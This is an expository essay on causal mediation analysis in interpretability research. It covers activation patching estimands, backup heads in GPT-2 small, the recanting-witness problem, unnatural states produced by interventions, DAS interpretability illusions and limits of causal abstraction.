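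The two cases that Heimersheim and Nanda imagined show what its sign means. If the model needs both C and D to be clean, noising either one costs the full effect of 1, and so does noising both. The cross-interaction is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either head is enough, noising one costs nothing and noising both costs 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. A positive value therefore indicates that two heads can stand in for each other. (INT has the opposite sign in these cases, because it compares noising with denoising.)

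Measuring components one at a time can badly underestimate those that can substitute for each other. In sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that knocking out the layer 1 MLP block lowered their score on this task by 0.374 logits, and knocking out the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.517. Knocking out both lowered it by 1.107, nearly a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects.

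In the indirect-object task, noising all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the whole model had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain the result. Noising only the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, which makes the cross-interaction between them and the circuit about −2.52. These heads help the model while the circuit works, but they push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised, so noising them too restores about 1.1 logits.

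A negative INT is not enough to identify a backup head. A true backup should have a larger NIE once the name movers are gone. The NIE of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 rises from −0.36 (harming the model) to 0.24 (helping it). But the NIE hardly changes for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, including head 10.10, even though INT is negative for all three.

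Removing the name movers changed the effect of head 10.7 the most, although it is a negative name mover and not a backup. Its NIE is −1.25 in the intact model and +0.27 without the name movers, a change of about 1.5 logits. Part of what looks like spare capacity may therefore be suppression that weakens when there is less to suppress, much like that of the MLP layers McGrath and colleagues observed.

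### The recanting witness

Vaidyanathan and colleagues connect interaction to an older problem in causal inference. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments can reveal the effect that a treatment has along some causal paths but not others. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients:

```
AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
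AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival
pneumonia → survival
AZT → survival
```

Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia must then have two values at once, its value with AZT where it affects survival directly and its value without AZT where it determines antibiotic use. Steen and Vansteelandt use the established term "recanting witness" for such a variable, by analogy with a witness who gives one account and then retracts it. By contrast, the same question can be answered for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

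An invented example shows why no experiment can settle the antibiotics question. Suppose 60% of patients get pneumonia with AZT and 40% without it. Doctors give antibiotics to everyone with pneumonia, and patients with pneumonia die only if they don't get them. The question is how many patients would survive if they all took AZT but got antibiotics only if they would have had pneumonia without it. If everyone who would get pneumonia without AZT would also get it with AZT, 20% of patients would have pneumonia and no antibiotics, and 80% would survive. If AZT instead protects those 40% and makes everyone else ill, 60% would have pneumonia and no antibiotics, and 40% would survive. Every possible experiment gives the same results in both cases, because we can't observe the same patient both with and without AZT.

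Avin and colleagues proved that this pattern always blocks identification from experiments, however many patients take part. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the case of two mediators in sequence, which has four paths from treatment to outcome. Under standard assumptions, the data identify the effects along two of these paths but not along the other two, which both pass through the witness.

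Researchers who study people therefore limit their questions to those their data can answer. Kawato (2026), in *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis*, reanalyzes an experiment with 265 participants in which a negative news story about an immigrant changed attitudes to immigration. The story could make people think that immigration does harm, which could make them anxious, and both could affect their attitudes. Kawato estimates the effect through anxiety alone and the effect through perceived harm, but the second estimate combines the direct route from perceived harm to attitudes with the route that also passes through anxiety. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) instead changes the definition, proposing a path-specific effect that remains identifiable when there is a recanting witness but differs from the one Avin and colleagues defined.

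In a transformer, the residual stream is a recanting witness for every head after the first layer, but an experimenter can send one version of it into the head and another around it. Denoising does this, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the PIE is the path-specific effect through the component with the bypass held at its contrast value. Path patching applies the same method to a single connection. Wang and colleagues could therefore measure how an S-inhibition head affects the output through the name movers' attention alone. No experiment on patients could isolate a path this way for AZT and antibiotics.

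Interaction comes from how the network combines its parts, not from the recanting witness, although the paper introduces the two together. If every layer after a head were linear, the stream would still be a recanting witness, but INT would be zero. In the toy model, the prompt affects M and B separately, so there is no recanting witness, yet INT is 1. Interaction would remain even if every effect were identifiable, as in the job-training example, where the certificate's effect was 12 points by one definition and 6 by the other.

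This leaves a choice between two estimands, the NIE and the PIE. The NIE measures how much the model would lose without a component's clean information while everything else stays in place, so it is the relevant figure for predicting the effect of removing the component. The PIE measures how much that information achieves alone. Head 9.9 shows that a component can have a small NIE and still have the largest PIE.

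### Patching one component at a time

An explanation of a circuit often uses an effect measured in one experiment to predict the result of another. For example, suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't determine whether that effect would be the same after an earlier head has changed.

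Suppose one number, A, summarizes an earlier head's output and another, B, a later head's. Both are 0 on the clean prompt, and the network normally sets B equal to A. Compare two theories of the output:

```
Theory 1:  Y = A + B
Theory 2:  Y = A + B + A × (B − A)
```

If an experimenter sets A to 1, B recomputes to 1 and both theories predict 2. If the experimenter sets B to 1 and leaves A at 0, both predict 1. The extra term is zero in every experiment of either kind. To distinguish the theories, the experimenter has to set A to 1 while holding B at 0, which gives 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second.

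The number of such hidden terms grows quickly with the number of heads. If the output is a cubic polynomial in the heads' values and the connections between heads are linear, the polynomial for two heads has 10 coefficients. Patching one head at a time determines 7 of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, it determines 16 of 56, leaving 71% undetermined. If the connection is a softmax, however, no polynomial term can stay hidden, and if it is a normalization step, only terms of degree five or higher can.

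Real activations scatter around any such curve, so no cubic term is perfectly hidden in practice. Kadu and colleagues measured how visible the term would be in 185 runs with GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of the runs, it was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together as when they patched them one at a time. This result describes the power of the experiments and doesn't show that the models contain such terms.

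To find out, they ran a four-point test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the three name movers, replaced both outputs with outputs from other prompts, and calculated

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean) − Y(clean, v) + Y(clean, clean)

where u is the replacement for the S-inhibition head and v the replacement for the name mover. T is zero if the name mover's effect stays the same after the S-inhibition head has changed. In the median run, T was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. (This is the root mean square over 256 combinations of replacements. The largest value in a run was typically 17.4%.)

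They then fixed two limits on the size of T in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts. T met both limits for all eight sentence templates. They also planned to compare these pairs with pairs of unrelated heads, but most of the values for the unrelated pairs were too close to rounding error to compare. Because their plan required every part to succeed, they still describe the result as exploratory.

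A researcher can't avoid the extra runs by fitting a curve to ordinary patching data. When Kadu and colleagues tried this with a cubic polynomial, its predictions of T were typically off by 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for simply predicting zero.

### Why 2.62% and −2.281 logits are compatible

T has the same form as INT, and both studies examined the same name movers. The main difference is how much else changes. INT for head 9.9 compares a clean run with a contrast run in which every name is different, no name repeats and all the other heads have changed accordingly. T changes one S-inhibition head in an otherwise clean run. The two can give different answers because a name mover's effect can be almost unaffected by one earlier head and still depend heavily on the whole bypass.

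S-inhibition heads are known to act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and hence what the name movers write. The four-point test also blocks this route, because the experimenter sets what the name mover under test writes.

Suppose a network consists of an S-inhibition signal S, a name to copy N, and a name mover that outputs S × N. S and N are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and the network's output Y equals the name mover's output. Noising S on the clean prompt lowers Y from 1 to 0, while denoising S on the contrast prompt leaves Y at 0 because N is still 0. The NIE of S is therefore 1, its PIE is 0 and its INT is 1, much like head 8.6. But in the four-point test, Y depends only on the value the experimenter gives the name mover, so T is exactly zero.

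The 2.62% therefore means that later layers combine the two heads' outputs almost additively once both are fixed. The heads may still depend on each other, and Kadu and colleagues point out that the result is consistent with the mechanism Wang and colleagues found by path patching.

### Removing interaction or reporting it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a researcher has to control for interaction to describe what a component does regardless of its surroundings, but they see no practical way to do this completely. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more larger sets. Switching from the NIE to the PIE removes INT from each head's score, but it also removes most of the heads that detect the repeated name. They recommend keeping INT and reporting it as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists do when a risk factor affects young and old people differently. A large INT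 indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt and that a ranking of single heads may miss parts of the mechanism.

Kadu and colleagues give narrower and stricter advice. They want anyone who reuses a head's effect in a new setting to run the four-point test there, and to state beforehand which replacements they will try and how small T must be. They also want researchers to record the internal states their experiments reach, since those states determine which theories the results can rule out. On this view, a single INT per head is too coarse because it doesn't identify which other component the head depends on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

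Reporting INT for single heads takes little extra computation. The clean and contrast runs are the same for every head, so a study that already does noising needs only one more run per head for each prompt pair, or 144 more per pair for GPT-2 small. A study that reports only one of the two effects should at least name it, because head 9.9 matters most by one effect and little by the other, in the same model on the same prompts.

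## Interventions that put a model in unnatural states

When an experimenter noises head 9.9, the head carries information about one set of names and the rest of the model about another. There may be no prompt that produces this combination. The measured effect is correct for the edited run, but researchers usually want to know what the head does on ordinary text. The edited run is evidence about that only if its internal state resembles states that ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues call this resemblance a fundamental assumption of causal interventions and say it often goes untested (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025). They mention experiments that multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

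### Consistency without overlap

Consistency connects the outcomes of interventions to the outcomes people have without them. Overlap ensures that there are such outcomes to connect to, by requiring that some people who receive treatment a have the mediator value m.

Patching can compute Y(a, M(a')) without overlap, but then there is no ordinary run to compare with the edited one. The result describes the network's equations in a state that ordinary text may never produce, so interpreting the effect still requires overlap.

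The strict form of the condition always fails, since a prompt produces only one activation per component. It might be enough for the edited state to be close to states that some prompts produce, and for later layers to respond to it much as they respond to those. The Colosseum prompt with one head's activation from the Louvre prompt might meet this weaker condition, because a sentence that mentions both landmarks could produce a similar mixture. The noise that split the name movers' attention between two names probably doesn't produce a state that meets it.

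### Mixing two natural activations

Grant and colleagues prove that replacing some of the numbers in one natural activation with those from another can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the disc. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because its distance from the center is √2.

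Their general theorem covers swaps of any set of coordinates. Every such swap stays inside the natural region only if each coordinate's values can occur with all possible values of the others. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The theorem is a geometric version of overlap, with some coordinates as the mediator and the rest as the bypass. Real activations tend to be correlated, so their natural region is unlikely to be a box.

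The theorem guarantees only that some swaps produce mixtures outside the region. If both activations are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9% of the mixtures fall outside it.

### How far edited activations are from natural ones

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts.
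- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and then reconstructs the activation from them. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from the same model with the originals.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a change of coordinates so that swapping some of the new coordinates between prompts gives the output that a simple hypothesized algorithm predicts. They tested a variant called Boundless DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters.

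Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The autoencoder's activations diverged even though nobody had changed a feature. The researchers stress that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid or its conclusions wrong.

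Steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, can involve very large edits. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors for two models had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, about 77 and 26 times the median length of a natural change in activation (2.74 and 0.78). When shortened to natural length, the vectors had almost no effect. In one of the models, a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length as the correct task's vector, had a larger effect (0.665, compared with 0.544). Successful steering at that scale is poor evidence that the model normally represents the task along that direction.

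Some researchers now check whether their interventions produce unnatural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3 kept the cosine similarity to the clean activation above 0.99 and the length within 0.91 to 1.10 times the original. These results rule out large distortions, but cosine similarity is a weak test here because 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000. An edit could also pass both checks and still combine features that never occur together.

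The library *reward-lens* (2026) instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the natural spread in each direction. By default, it flags activations with a distance above 2. A typical draw from a 64-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 8 from the mean, so without a correction for dimension, this threshold would flag nearly every natural output of an attention head.

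### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether divergence matters depends on how later layers process it. If the next operation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the product is unchanged because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless to claims about the product, though it could mislead someone studying the individual multiplications within it.

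Divergence is pernicious if it produces the expected behavior through a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example has four inputs and three units:

```
u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
```

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B states.

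| State | h | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so the experiment looks successful even though the answer in case 1 comes entirely from u3, which is zero in every natural state.

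The same patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a signal from the context that favors it. With the first patched state, the network switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75. With any natural state, it would need a signal of at least 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with signals of 0.75 or less would miss the difference. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that later layers could respond to.

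Moving the first patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused it. The test is less convincing than it looks, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and its sum is zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Moving the second patched state sends it to the same point, so it loses its effect too, even though it works through u1, just as the first natural A state does.

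### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the DAS training objective to reduce divergence. Suppose an edited activation should encode particular values of two variables. They average the natural activations that encode the same pair of values, and the loss penalizes the edited activation for differing from this average in position or direction.

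In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on the penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, which is how often the edited model gave the predicted output. Another version of the penalty applies only to the coordinates DAS has linked to a variable. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this version alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

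The penalty and the usual objective gave nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but the penalty gave better results when the model was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Runs with less divergence in training also tended to transfer better (R² = 0.73).

They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't target pernicious divergence and that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target can also be wrong, as the average A state is in their three-unit example.

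### A patch through a dormant direction

DAS can find a direction that changes the output as predicted without being one the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

```
h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2·h2 + h3
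```

The output does not depend on h1, so h1 is disconnected. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is zero on every input, so h2 is dormant. All the information passes through h3.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1, and an experimenter patches in values from a run on x = 5. Replacing h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching instead along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 replaces the sum h1 + h2, raising it from 1 to 5. Because the direction weights both numbers equally, the patch adds 2 to each. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

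Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5. The second uses the variation in h1 to switch on h2, without changing h3. The first also produces an unnatural state, because it makes h1 and h3 differ when they are always equal on real inputs, but this difference is harmless because the output does not depend on h1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained DAS to find a single direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP block and once in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. Its hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit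 difference between the right and wrong names, where 100% removes it entirely, and how often the model then preferred the wrong name.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
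| Stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the activation along the MLP direction removes nearly half the logit difference, yet replacing the whole hidden layer slightly increases the difference. The MLP direction also loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the stream direction keeps most of its effect. (In the stream, a part of the direction is disconnected if the name movers' attention can't respond to it.)

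Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation, that the MLP block contains two real signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one. They thought this unlikely because they could still find such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend using DAS on the stream itself and confirming its results with other experiments.

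### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effects as facts about the geometry of distributed representations and say that well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

Their main argument applies the disconnected-part test to h3 in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues considered a faithful direction. The part of h3's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is a fifth of the original change. By this test, h3 would also count as an illusion.

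This counterexample depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so h3 passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, which is wrong for this network. But the direction between h1 and h2 also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the faithful direction here, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. This limitation is less severe in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP's hidden layer can affect the output.

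Whether a direction counts as illusory may also depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the three hidden values of the small network could make the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs. Someone who doesn't accept components as natural boundaries has less reason to call the MLP direction illusory.

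Wu and colleagues also regard a direction that reverses only 4.2% of preferences as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer in effect that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so half the logit difference is a lot for one of them. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not generalize to other facts. This objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which was tested on separate names, objects and sentence templates. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

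The dispute has since shifted towards measurement. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare patching a direction learned by DAS with replacing the whole residual stream vector at the same place. They trained DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer, sentence region and task in six small models. At 16,489 of these, patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole vector. On a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, replacing the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, and patching the DAS direction produced 86%.

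Patching one direction of an activation can change the output more than replacing the whole activation does, if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect. Suppose the prompt changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Replacing the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes it by 1.207, because the patch also moves the second number, which the prompt doesn't change. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. If the output depended only on the second number, replacing the whole activation would have no effect, but patching along the 45-degree direction would change the output by 0.5. In that case the first number is disconnected and the second is dormant, which is the combination Makelov and colleagues described.

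Patching along a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation vector. Much of this excess comes from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared. Changes in how later heads distributed attention across positions accounted for 58% of the original excess. Checking the length of an edit wouldn't reveal the excess, because patching along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing the whole vector.

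Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call the excess an illusion. For claims about how the network ordinarily operates, it should count only as behavior an experimenter can induce. But the size of an effect doesn't show which directions are faithful. The stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the whole stream, at 140.7% to 123.6%. In the three-number network, the illusory direction and the whole hidden layer both give exactly 5, so comparing their effects would not reveal the problem.

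### What each remedy does to the estimand

Replacing a whole component's value with its value from a real prompt avoids mixing numbers from different prompts within that component. The estimand is again Y(a, M(a')), now for the whole component rather than a direction inside it. The component's value is natural, but its combination with the activations that bypass the component may not be. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the residual stream vectors at two words of a movie review, and in two of the layers this changed the output more than 1.2 times as much as replacing the entire review did.

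Researchers can also draw the replacement at random from the activations that contrast prompts produce, as in the interventional effects that Chetty and Imai describe. In 2014, VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed such effects, also called stochastic effects, for human studies. Nguyen, Ogburn and colleagues note in *Causal mediation analysis* (2023) that interventional effects don't require cross-world independence. To estimate these effects from recorded data, researchers still need overlap between the drawn values and those that occur under the other treatment.

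Two invented prompt pairs in the toy model Y = M + B + MB show how the random draw changes the estimand.

| Pair | M(a) | M(a') | B(a) | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 8 |

Patching within pairs lowers the average output from 6 to 4, an NIE of 2. Drawing M at random from the two contrast values lowers it to 3. Drawing M at random from the two *clean* values also lowers it, to 5, because M and B are normally high together and the random draw breaks that link. The interventional indirect effect is the difference between the two random draws, 5 − 3 = 2. It equals the average NIE here because M changes by the same amount in both pairs. A researcher who compares the intact run with random contrast draws will report 3, but one unit of that comes from breaking the link between M and B, not from the difference between clean and contrast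 prompts.

Random draws can make the combination of mediator and bypass less natural, even though each value comes from a real prompt. Drawing only from prompts similar to the clean one reduces this problem. The more similar the prompts must be, the closer the draw comes to an ordinary patch between matched prompts.

Constraining edits to natural activations changes the estimand to the effect of the nearest edit the constraint allows. The counterfactual latent loss pulls that edit towards an average, which may lack details of the individual prompt that the original activation carried. If it does, the effect includes the loss of those details. Constraining one component's activation also doesn't make it consistent with activations in the rest of the network.

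Replacing a full cut with its values from a real prompt is the only intervention that guarantees an entirely natural state from that point on, but it measures the total effect and can't isolate any component. Isolating a component breaks some of its correlations with the rest of the network. Minimal pairs keep the mixed state closer to both natural runs, though they can hide components such as the induction heads.

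## From effects of activations to claims about concepts and mechanisms

Suppose the two prompts are closely matched, the edited state looks natural, and copying one activation from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The activation may represent the city, but the answer could also change if it represented the landmark, the country, or just "Paris" as the next word to write.

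Another prompt could rule out the possibility that the Louvre activation carries only the word "Paris". Patching the activation into "People near the Colosseum speak" should change the answer from "Italian" to "French" if it carries the landmark, the city or the country, but not if it carries only the word. A claim about a concept implies predictions about many such interventions, and a typical patching study performs only a few of them.

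### An algorithm as a hypothesis

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Here the complicated model is the network, and the simple one is an algorithm that a person can read. Geiger and colleagues connect the two with an alignment, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into a value of that variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether we translate before or after running:

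```
translate(run the network under an intervention)
    = run the algorithm under the translated intervention
```

Their example is a task with four shapes. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm is

```
P = (shape 1 = shape 2)
Q = (shape 3 = shape 4)
answer = (P = Q)
```

The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to the network and the algorithm in parallel. In the input (△, △, △, □), only the first pair matches, and in (□, △, △, △), only the second pair does, so the correct answer to both is False. If we run the algorithm on the first input but take the value of P from the second, P and Q are both false, so the algorithm answers True. If certain neurons represent P, copying their activations from the second input's run into the first's should make the network answer True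 as well. This is a demanding prediction because neither input produces that answer by itself.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, giving 6,561 swaps for each of the two variables and 531,441 for both at once. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, and checked with code that it passes them all. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which neurons to use, or whether the variable lines up with neurons at all. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the activations first.

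### Mediation as a three-variable chain

According to Geiger and colleagues, any alignment amounts to three operations on the network's causal graph. Marginalization drops variables, variable merge combines several into one, and value merge treats different values of a variable as the same.

Mediation analysis needs only the first two. We can merge the whole prompt into X, the chosen neurons into M and the output into Y, and drop the rest. If every route from X to Y passes through M, the result is the chain X → M → Y, and the indirect effect through M equals the total effect. Otherwise, the graph also has a direct arrow from X to Y.

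M keeps all its original values in this graph, so if it was a vector of 4,096 numbers, it still is. To say that M represents the city, a researcher also has to merge values, so that every activation that "The Colosseum is in" or "The Pantheon is in" might produce counts as "Rome". An indirect effect doesn't justify that step, however large it is. Ablation provides even less support for the claim, because its simplified model contains only a switch for whether the component is intact. As Geiger and colleagues note, ablation may show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

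Values can also be divided too finely. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if the activations for all Roman landmarks have the same effect, calling one of them a representation of the Colosseum wrongly suggests that the Pantheon's would have had a different effect.

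### When any algorithm fits

Most studies translate activations with linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. Geiger and colleagues worry that allowing only linear maps could rule out real structure, and their theory allows non-linear maps too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be aligned with any algorithm that gives the same outputs on the inputs under study.

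One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the last position of a transformer. Another is that some activation exists for every possible output.

An invented example with the shape task shows why these are enough. Suppose that by some late layer the network has already worked out the answer. The activation there consists of two numbers, and the network answers True whenever the first is positive. Take one input of each kind:

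| Input | P | Q | Answer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match | true | true | True | (1, 5) |
| Neither pair matches | false | false | True | (2, −1) |
| Only the first matches | true | false | False | (−1, 3) |
| Only the second matches | false | true | False | (−3, 0) |

A flexible enough map can send these four points to the four combinations of P and Q. To make P false in the first row, the experimenter translates (1, 5) into (true, true), changes that to (false, true), and translates back. This gives (−3, 0) and the answer False, which matches the algorithm's output. Every other swap also lands on one of the four activations, so the accuracy is 100%. But the comparison of P with Q is in the map, not in any computation after this layer.

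No linear map can do this here. Copying P from either row into the other should turn True into False. With a linear map, these two edits change the activation by opposite amounts, so they can't both lower the first number. The linear search therefore fails, which is the correct result because the network made the comparison earlier.

Sutter and colleagues found something similar in practice when they repeated the original DAS experiments on this task. With more powerful maps, the first layer was no longer easier to align with the algorithm than later ones. Non-linear maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. On the indirect-object task, their maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. They also found alignments for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

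A linear map may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, but with an unrestricted map, researchers can find whatever algorithm they had in mind. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. They see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information.

One reply is to assume linearity and defend the assumption on the evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that realizes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The two papers disagree partly about what counts as linear. Both cite work by Engels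 and colleagues, which Sutter's team lists as evidence against linearity and the other paper describes as showing linear features that need several dimensions. The lack of known non-linear examples is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since most researchers have searched with linear maps.

Another reply is that the map's complexity carries information, even if nobody knows how much complexity to allow. In the experiments, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score as the Pythia models learned the indirect-object task. At a minimum, a researcher can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If that also scores 100%, the score is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Testing the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on should also help, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that a map learned from some inputs will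 work on others.

### Who chooses the variables

Researchers must choose the variables before they can run any of these tests. Geiger and colleagues want the theory to leave open which units are right, and they treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Mueller and colleagues, in their 2024 survey of mediators, argued that the best kind depends on the purpose of the study. Neurons and heads are easy to list and overwrite because they come with the architecture, but one neuron may help represent several concepts. A learned direction may correspond more closely to a concept, but it depends on the data and the search method. The head is the right mediator for someone who wants to shrink a model by deleting heads, whatever those heads represent. Someone who wants to stop a model from using an applicant's gender needs a variable closer to gender.

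I think it's right to judge mediators by purpose when choosing among units that all pass their tests, but this can't replace the tests.

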